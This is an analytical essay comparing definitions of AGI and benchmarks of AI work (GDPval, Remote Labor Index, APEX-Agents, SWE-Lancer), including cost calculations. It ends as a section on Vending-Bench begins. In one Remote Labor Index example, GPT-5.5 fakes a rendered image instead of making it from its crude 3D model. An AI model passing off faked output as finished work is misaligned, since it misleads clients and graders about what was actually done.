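Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. It is a rate, not money already received, and it doesn't subtract costs. The threshold was for total profits over many years. At a steady $70 billion a year and a 20% profit margin, OpenAI would need about seven years to make $100 billion. It has not had a margin like that. The Decoder reported in late 2024 that OpenAI was operating at a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Revenue has risen a great deal in the almost two years since that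 forecast, but computing costs may have as well.

People also run OpenAI, deciding what to build and what to charge, and negotiating with customers and with Microsoft. The company's revenue shows that customers will pay a lot for AI, much as a tractor maker's revenue shows that farmers will pay for tractors. It doesn't measure how much of a customer's work the product does without help, which is what the charter's definition is about.

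### Nadella's growth yardstick

Nadella has proposed a different economic standard. In a podcast in February 2025, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" and argued that the real test would be world output growing by 10% a year. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly 23 years. At 10%, it would double in about seven.

A test based on growth in world output is hard to fake, because national statistical offices compile the figures and no AI company can raise world output by training a model on the test. It also avoids the denominator problem, since nobody has to decide what counts as "most". But a growth rate doesn't identify the cause of the growth. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades without AI. The result also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, so a very capable system might take years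 to affect it.

The four-occupation economy shows how far Nadella's standard is from the charter's. At the original prices, output rises 28%, from $5.3 million to $6.8 million, after the AI takes over bookkeeping and software and the 30 displaced workers move to new jobs. If that took ten years, it would add about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth. An AI could therefore outperform humans at 57% of work, measured by wages, while growth stayed well below 10%. People would probably buy more software as it got cheaper, which would raise growth, but care and driving would still limit it.

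Nadella also had reason to prefer a distant threshold while the old contract was in force, because Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI arrived. Altman suggested that AGI was near, and its arrival would free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft. Both men may have been sincere, but each favoured the standard that suited his company.

### What OpenAI claimed in 2026

Altman has been inconsistent about whether the term AGI matters. In August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of having a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when they got there, and would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

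At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president went further and suggested that people may later date AGI to about this model. This is a guess about how people will look back, well short of a declaration that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel. By September 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on such a declaration, so its leaders could speak loosely about AGI with much less at stake.

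OpenAI's account of its own research that month also suggests that it was still some way from the charter's standard. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. Such a system is hardly "highly autonomous", and AI research is only one kind of work, which OpenAI has every reason to automate first.

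## The case for judging ability and not economic results

If hospitals refuse to let an AI diagnose patients, it earns nothing from diagnosis, however good it is. Critics of economic tests therefore want to define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. The best-known statement of this view is *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, which assesses both OpenAI's definition and Suleyman's test.

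### Potential and deployment

The fourth of Morris and colleagues' six principles for defining AGI is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system qualifies once somebody has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks well enough, even if no customer ever uses it. They contrast a definition that requires AI to have replaced a certain amount of labour, which depends on deployment, with one that requires only that AI be capable of replacing it.

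The main argument for judging ability is that deployment also depends on law and public attitudes. Suppose one country licenses AI bookkeepers and its neighbour bans them. If a model had to have replaced workers to count as AGI, the same model could qualify in the first country but not in the second.

Testing potential is also safer, because testers can check in a sandbox whether a system can deceive people or do advanced biochemistry, without waiting for it to do either in the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for watching specific abilities because an AI could threaten national security even if it can't fold clothes or drive a car. A cyberattack doesn't require thousands of companies to adopt the AI first, so economic results would be a very late warning.

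Morris and colleagues partly approve of the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it concerns performance rather than inner workings and because economic value offers a possible yardstick. They object that it has an "implied need for deployment". But the charter uses the word "outperform", and an AI can outperform translators in a trial before any publisher hires it. On that reading, the definition is close to the kind they accept. Their objection applies much more strongly to Nadella's growth yardstick, which depends on adoption.

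"Levels of AGI" describes Suleyman's test as narrower than OpenAI's definition but praises its emphasis on long, realistic tasks that people value. The paper matches Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence to "Competent AGI", which performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. It places OpenAI's definition two levels higher, just below superintelligence. The lower placement suits Suleyman's general idea better than his test, because the median skilled adult can't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

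They also worry that an agent whose only target is profit may pursue it in ways people don't want. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’* similarly questioned in 2023 whether the AI's product would be any good or help anyone. Suleyman's later requirement that the money be made legally rules out fraud, but not a subscription that is frustrating to cancel. This is a good reason to add rules to the test but not to doubt the result, since an agent that made $1 million from such subscriptions would still have shown considerable ability.

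### Slow diffusion

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which undoubtedly worked and affected the world at once. They expect that it will be unclear whether AGI has been achieved, and that its effects will not be immediate.

They argue that a new ability affects the economy only through diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology into ordinary use. Once a model can do a job, companies still have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted.

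If this is right, an economic test will detect AI's abilities late. If an AI could do nearly all of accountancy today but firms took 15 years to adopt it, the test would not detect the change until about 2041, when the original model would be long obsolete.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an AI that met the charter's definition would matter a great deal. But they call the definition "a property of the state of the world", not of the AI, and they think it is a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. In their example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities, because society won't let it run large experiments on people by itself.

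This example fits badly with the essay's own distinction between capability, which is how well a system solves specified tasks, and power, which is what people allow it to do. An AI that could design a drug trial and analyse the results, but had no permission to run one, would lack power, not capability. Testing an AI before using it is imperfect, but it isn't a category error. Employers test applicants before hiring them, and a hospital could test an AI on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

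Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to replace economic tests with ability tests either. They think benchmarks encourage developers to chase scores without making anything useful, and that nobody can know whether a system could automate real work until people have tried to use it widely. In their view, people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. Their argument is a strong objection to using economic results as an alarm, but it gives only limited support to judging AGI by ability.

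### The trading program and the scholar

Profit is not a sufficient test of general intelligence. A program that buys shares on one exchange and sells them on another a few milliseconds later for slightly more might earn millions of dollars a year without being able to answer an email. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

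Suleyman's test is set in retail, which excludes the trading program, and he didn't propose it as a test for AGI. But other people do treat making money as sufficient proof of AGI. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved because an AI agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. If that many agents couldn't build a company like Nvidia, a hit app is poor evidence that they can do everything people can.

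The trading program is a weak objection to the work definition, since trading is a tiny part of paid work. A stronger objection comes from imagining an economy where 80% of paid work is growing wheat. A robot that grew wheat better than people but could do nothing else would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it would count as AGI. The charter's definition therefore implies generality only when an economy contains many different jobs. Modern economies do, so this objection is mostly theoretical.

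*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the charter's definition more bluntly, calling it "clearly not general" because it covers only tasks with economic worth. But the paper sets a standard that hardly any practical definition could meet, since it also rejects definitions based on human cognition, arguing that human cognition isn't general either.

The second counterexample is an able scholar with no savings, whose visa forbids her to work or trade. She earns nothing but is obviously intelligent, so profit isn't necessary for general intelligence. Organisers of a profit test can solve part of this problem by providing the capital and permissions, but many excellent scholars would still lose the money.

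No single scholar outperforms humans at most work, so the equivalent counterexample to the work definition is an AI that could do nearly every job better than people but that its developer has never released. If "outperform" refers to work the AI has done for customers, this system isn't AGI, which seems absurd. If it refers to what the AI can do, the system is AGI and the counterexample fails. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by writing "can outperform".

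### Work without a price

Prices are a poor guide to the value of some work, especially care. Suppose two neighbours stop looking after their own children and each pays the other $30,000 a year to do it instead. The total value of paid work rises by $60,000, but the children get much the same care as before and neither neighbour is more skilled. A definition that counts only paid work would include this care after the swap but not before it.

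One way to include unpaid care in the total is to value it at a hired carer's wage. But researchers then have to estimate a price that nobody has paid, and economic measures were appealing because customers had already set the prices.

Scientific research often makes no money, or makes it only much later. Number theory had almost no commercial use until the 1970s, when cryptographers began basing codes on it. Morris and colleagues rate DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at that one task. Anyone can download its published predictions for free, so revenue from them would be a poor measure of their scientific value.

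Morris and colleagues similarly doubt that economic measures capture artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they concede that such measures may do so indirectly. Creativity produces books and films that people buy, and emotional intelligence may help somebody succeed as a chief executive. They would prefer to count any task that people value, including for social or artistic reasons. That is fairer to unpaid work such as raising children, but researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of task.

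Physical work is a weaker objection, because employers do pay for it. Weighting by wages can reduce its importance, as in the four-occupation economy, where care workers were half the workforce but earned 28% of the wages. But most ability definitions leave physical work out altogether. METR, for example, uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work in its charter either, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter's wording does cover physical work, though, and a nurse or a plumber might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

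### Problems with ability tests

An ability definition also needs a test. Profit is easy to check, but *Levels of AGI* doesn't provide a test of ability. Morris and colleagues describe what a good benchmark should contain, but leave open which tasks to use and how many a system must pass. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI on how well they can settle disputes, gives the framework only partial credit for testability.

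Researchers have since proposed more concrete ability tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

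That zero identifies a specific weakness, which an economic test can't do. Suleyman named reliable memory as one of the main obstacles to passing his test, but an agent's losses wouldn't show whether memory was to blame. The total score is less helpful, because a system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage would score 90% even though it couldn't remember the previous day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

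Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties. They compare the AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Separate results show weaknesses more clearly, but an AI could beat the sample's median in every faculty and still be worse at radiology than a trained radiologist. They also admit that researchers lack good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

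A more serious problem is that test scores can rise a lot while work hardly changes. Alex Imas, an economist who leads research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". Slow adoption of AI would explain this without any fault in the tests. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the economy has changed little partly because agents lack the ability to work together in an organisation. Most benchmarks don't measure this ability because they test a single agent.

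Shane Legg, the new essay's third author, also cowrote *Levels of AGI*. The new essay defines thresholds of ability, including "minimal AGI", by how they would transform the economy. These thresholds still describe abilities, so they are consistent with the principle in *Levels of AGI* of judging potential, but Legg now finds economic effects useful for deciding which abilities matter.

Ability is also hard to verify if nobody can use it. Morris and colleagues require a demonstration, so a developer can't just assert that its secret model could do everything. But a demonstration can mislead. They judged that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, could draw as well as an expert but might be only "competent" in practice, because most users found it too hard to write good instructions. They therefore recommend benchmarks that approximate deployed performance, which makes the benchmarks more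 like trials at work.

### Profit as evidence

The two counterexamples show that profit can't define AGI, but it can still be useful evidence. Doctors check for fever when they suspect flu, even though some people with flu have no fever and many fevers have other causes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of income in humans. The link is probably weaker for AI, because a person who is good at trading can usually do other tasks too, such as writing an email, while an AI system that trades well may not be able to.

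How strongly a pass on a profit test suggests broad ability depends on how often narrow systems also pass. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers think a certain AI has a 10% chance of being broadly able, and that broadly able systems pass 30% of the time. If narrow systems also pass 30% of the time, a pass should leave the observers' estimate at 10%. The less often the test's rules allow narrow systems to pass, the more a pass should raise that estimate.

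| Rules of the test | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a system which passes is broadly able |
|---|---|---|
| Must invent and sell a product | 3% | 53% |
| Any legal way of making money | 15% | 18% |

The first row is the able systems that pass (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030) divided by all the systems that pass (0.030 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.057). In the second row, trading programs and other specialists also pass, so a pass is much weaker evidence of general ability, which is another reason to keep the retail setting.

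A failure would be much less informative. Under the stricter rules, it would lower the 10% chance only to about 7%, because most broadly able systems would fail too.

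## Does expert-quality output on set tasks amount to doing the job?

Evaluations on set tasks fall between economic tests and tests of ability. Before anyone hires an AI, they measure what it can do, as Morris and colleagues wanted, but they use tasks taken from work that employers and clients pay for.

The two main benchmarks gave very different results in 2026. On GDPval, which is mostly office work, a leading model matched or beat professionals in about 85% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which is made up of freelance projects, the best model scored about 16%. Neither figure is the share of human work that AI can do.

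### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI named GDPval after gross domestic product (GDP), because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to GDP. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of United States GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, then picked the five mainly digital occupations in each sector with the highest total wages.

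To decide which occupations were digital, OpenAI had GPT-4o classify every task listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists 44 occupations, five in each of eight sectors and four in retail. Registered nurses qualified, but GDPval tests the paperwork of nursing, such as care plans, so a high score is no evidence that a model could dress a wound.

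The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or a legal brief. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, summarises several of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

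Other professionals then reviewed each task, about five times on average, to check that it was typical of the occupation and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for errors and for being too simple. The final set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so a concierge's work affects the score as much as a software developer's. This is closest to counting occupations, which gave a different answer from counting wages in the imaginary economy of four occupations. The score therefore doesn't show whether an AI has reached "most" work by wages or by number of workers.

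### Blind grading and the scores

Human experts grade only 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and OpenAI has made these public. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes over an hour on average. At launch, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A model's win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

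The grading wasn't perfectly blind. Some graders may have guessed which deliverables came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement between two graders averaged 71%, counting identical verdicts as full agreement and cases where only one grader called a tie as half agreement. Either many of the deliverables were close in quality, or professionals want different things from the same document.

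Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Its documents and slides looked especially good, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later listed scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

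The charter's definition requires AI to outperform humans, so the relevant figure is GPT-5.2 Pro's 60%, which is already more than half. But the charter's threshold is most economically valuable work, and the 60% was measured on 220 well-specified tasks from mainly digital occupations.

A model that loses a comparison with a human expert may still have done useful work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases and rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. In the rest, they found it usable but weaker than the human version. "Catastrophic" covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and applied to about 3% of the losses, or roughly 2% of all GPT-5's work. An average score doesn't show how much these failures matter, since a bookkeeper who advised one client in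 50 to commit fraud would lose the job even if the other accounts were good.

### How human checking reduces the savings

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI claimed that the best models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It acknowledged that these figures counted only the model's running time and price, not the human supervision the work would require. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time and cost when a professional checks the AI's work and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough.

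A professional took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361 at median US wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar. Checking a deliverable took a grader 109 minutes, at a cost of $86. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time a human needs for the whole task and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

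With the paper's win rate of 39% for GPT-5, the total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. A professional with GPT-5 would work about 1.12 times as fast as one without it, whereas GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast. The saving in cost was also small, with unaided work costing 1.18 times as much. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first made professionals slower.

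AI saves time only when the work it spares the professional (*wH*) exceeds the time it adds (*M* + *R*). With GPT-5's running time, a model has to win about 28% of the time to break even. Review time also limits the gains from better models. Even if a model worked instantly and always won, someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the output of a 404-minute task, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.7 times. If GPT-5.5's 84.9% were the pass rate and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be about 2.3 times.

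Some of the assumptions count against the AI. A professional could repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and would probably get faster at checking with practice. The calculation also leaves out the checking that human work often needs. Other assumptions favor the AI. GDPval's graders probably spotted mistakes more easily because they could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which an employer wouldn't have. The formula also leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

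### Why GDPval-AA ranks models without comparing them with people

Because human grading is slow and expensive, the research company Artificial Analysis has adapted the 220 public tasks into a ranking called GDPval-AA. According to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the models work as agents with web access and a command line, and judges compare their deliverables in pairs without knowing which model produced each. Brand and Burnham noted that in February 2026 the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro.

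The results become Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means the stronger model wins about ten comparisons for each one it loses, whether both models are excellent or both are terrible. If every model improved equally, the gaps would stay the same. Elo ratings can show how AI compares with professionals only if the comparisons include professionals' work, and the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed didn't include any.

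Artificial Analysis has since revised the ranking. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the second version used human work to anchor the scale, which would allow some comparison with people. Version 2.1 instead gives an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fixed rating of 1,600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the usual scale, a model rated 1,700 would beat DeepSeek's model about 64% of the time, but that rating doesn't show whether it would beat a human professional, such as an accountant.

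The ranking can also change for reasons other than ability. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was six points ahead on the company's overall index. A 45-point gap means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns on a typical task, compared with 45 for Sol. Its lower rating may therefore reflect how soon it stops working by default, and a scaffold that made it check its documents again might close the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues had earlier raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by telling it to inspect its files for formatting errors before submitting them and making some changes to the scaffold.

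### Freelance jobs with real prices

GDPval estimated each task's value by multiplying hours by wages. Freelance jobs make this unnecessary because a client has already agreed a price. In February 2025, Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs with a combined price of $1 million. A model "earned" the price of every job it completed. The best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. Most of this came from choosing between proposals by human engineers, and the rest from writing code.

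Nobody paid the model. The prices only weight the score, so a $5,000 job counts a hundred times as much as a $50 one. The resemblance to Suleyman's $1 million is also superficial, because SWE-Lancer supplies the jobs, whereas an agent in Suleyman's test has to find customers and persuade them to pay.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, music, product design and data analysis. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The freelancer took 60 hours to complete the project. Across all the projects, the mean completion time was 29 hours and the median was 11.5.

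The projects cost $143,991 in total, an average of about $600 each. Mazeika and colleagues give a slightly higher mean, $632.60, which doesn't match their total. A few expensive projects raise the mean, and the median is only $200.

The index excludes physical work, anything that required talking to a client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes categories that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming. As a result, it contains far more visual work than most AI evaluations.

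Evaluators receive the brief, the client's files, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's. They judge whether the AI's version meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people assess each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

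Most early failures were basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official ranking, attributes 46% of them to poor quality, including childlike drawings, and 36% to incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. About 18% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. In some architectural projects, the house changed shape from one view to the next. Most successes were in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and finding data.

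### From 2.5% to 15.8%

At the launch, an agent called Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, because the figure covered only 218 of the projects at that point. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

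The models were also working under much better conditions in July than at the launch.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Scaffold | A command line, or a desktop with little of the relevant software | Claude Code or Codex, with control of a desktop and over 30 professional programs |

The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, for the first agent to revise. Some of the sixfold rise in the top score must therefore have come from more time, money and software, but these can't explain all of it. Brand and Burnham learned that the developers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when testing Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%.

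Comparing the July models with each other is fairer. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but it also costs more to run, and the Center for AI Safety set both budgets high enough that most projects finished before reaching the limit. The model itself therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems could do by the autumn of 2026.

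The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to pass about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

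One brief asked for a redesigned bathroom as a 3D model, with realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured model and faked a picture with an image generator. To notice this, a judge had to open the model in the right program, and current AI agents are worst at that kind of computer use. AI judges may therefore be good enough for a ranking like GDPval-AA, but a claim that AI matches professionals needs human graders.

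More surprisingly, the models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as the time a human needed went up. In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks that took a professional under two hours. The length of task an AI can complete is a common measure of its ability and works well in programming, but on the Remote Labor Index other factors matter more. For example, an AI may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a trained musician could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish in minutes a digital illustration that would take a person hours.

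### What an accepted project costs

An AI that completes one project in six might still be worth using if its attempts were cheap enough. A rough check is to divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. The spending on each project isn't public, but the budget caps give an upper limit.

| Model | Budget cap | Automation rate | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |
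| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | about $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | about $600 |

The average freelancer's price was about $600. If each attempt reached its cost cap, the best model would be the most expensive way to get a finished project, and Opus 4.8 would cost about the same as a person. A client who tried Fable 5 on every project and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would pay up to $150 for each attempt, plus $600 in the 84% of cases where the attempt failed. The average would be up to $655 per project, compared with $600 for hiring the freelancer straight away.

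These figures are only a rough guide. Most projects finished without reaching the cap, so the true cost of an attempt was lower. If Fable 5 spent $90 on average, an accepted project would cost about $570. The accepted projects may also have been priced above or below the average, though probably not far below, because the models did no better on short projects and price rises with length. But the calculation leaves out the cost of checking which deliverables are good. If checking cost $86 per attempt, as in GDPval, it would add about $540 to the cost of each of Fable 5's accepted projects.

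Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which is how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the client uses the cheaper of the human and the AI for each one. A project that the AI fails keeps its human price. If Fable 5's 38 successes had average human prices and cost $150 each with the AI, the client would save about $17,100, or 12% of the total. But the other 202 attempts would cost up to $30,300, which autoflation doesn't include. Leaving out that cost amounts to assuming that the client already knows which projects an AI can do. Experienced clients might learn to predict this fairly well, and then AI would save them money long before its automation rate was high.

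### Why one evaluation gives 74% and another 4%

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third evaluation, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, an agent must decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The files it needs are in a folder that also contains documents about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws.

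| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
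| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't be the main explanation, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but ranks in the middle. The type of output probably matters more. AI models are better with text than with images and sound, and most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. An illustrator and an accountant would draw very different conclusions about AI from these results, and both might be right about their own work.

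Mercor's reviewers used language models to help make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of a banking analyst's ordinary work. The messy folders also require AI to find the right document, which is often part of the job but is a difficulty that GDPval removes.

Scaffolds probably lowered some of the scores. The Remote Labor Index gave agents a Linux desktop, which doesn't support Photoshop, so they had to use less capable programs. In APEX-Agents, an agent has to manage 79 tools. Brand and Burnham suspect that it would do better with a simple coding scaffold, because many of these tools only wrap standard software that the models can already use. Such failures are closer to deployment problems than to a lack of ability, though a client wouldn't pay a human freelancer who couldn't open the files either.

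Averaging the three scores or picking one as the real figure would be a mistake, because each is an estimate for a very different kind of work.

### Why a perfect score wouldn't automate the job

In all three evaluations, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague for a missing figure and revise a draft after criticism. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer, who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. A GDPval task begins after that decision, when somebody has already specified the brief and collected the documents.

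Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail in GDPval's requests helps the model. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better, but the result shows that some of the skill in a GDPval deliverable comes from the person who wrote the request.

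GDPval also covers only part of each occupation. The 220 tasks that experts graded involve 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. They left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, on a company's own software or on talking to other people. New employees usually take longest to learn these parts of a job.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. Brand and Burnham compare this with software engineering, where AI already writes much of the code. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is more critical. It calls predicting job automation from complex benchmarks fundamentally flawed, and uses GDPval as its main example.

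A low score on set tasks is evidence that a model can't do the job. A model that can't prepare a usable quote from a clear request and a price list certainly can't manage the customer's account, unless its scaffold caused the failure. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can do the job, because an account manager also has to win the customer and notice when the customer is unhappy.

Jobs can disappear even if AI can't do any of them completely. Suppose a lawyer spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents and 25 hours on meetings, negotiations and deciding what to draft. If AI does all the drafting and the lawyer spends four hours checking it, the week's work takes 29 hours. A firm with ten such lawyers could do the same work with eight, or keep all ten and take on more clients. The choice would depend on how many clients wanted a lawyer at the new price.

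To test whether AI can do a whole job, researchers would need to give it a long-running one in which early mistakes cause problems later and nobody gathers the right files in advance. Brand and Burnham similarly call for more complete tasks in the messy context of real work.

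## Can an AI run a simulated business for a year?

A vending machine is about the smallest business that still has suppliers, stock, prices and customers. No single part of running one is hard, but the operator has to coordinate them all for months, and a bad order one week leaves empty slots the next. In February 2025 Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, simulated this business in *Vending-Bench*. They used it to measure long-term coherence, meaning an agent's ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps.

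### Five hundred dollars and one machine

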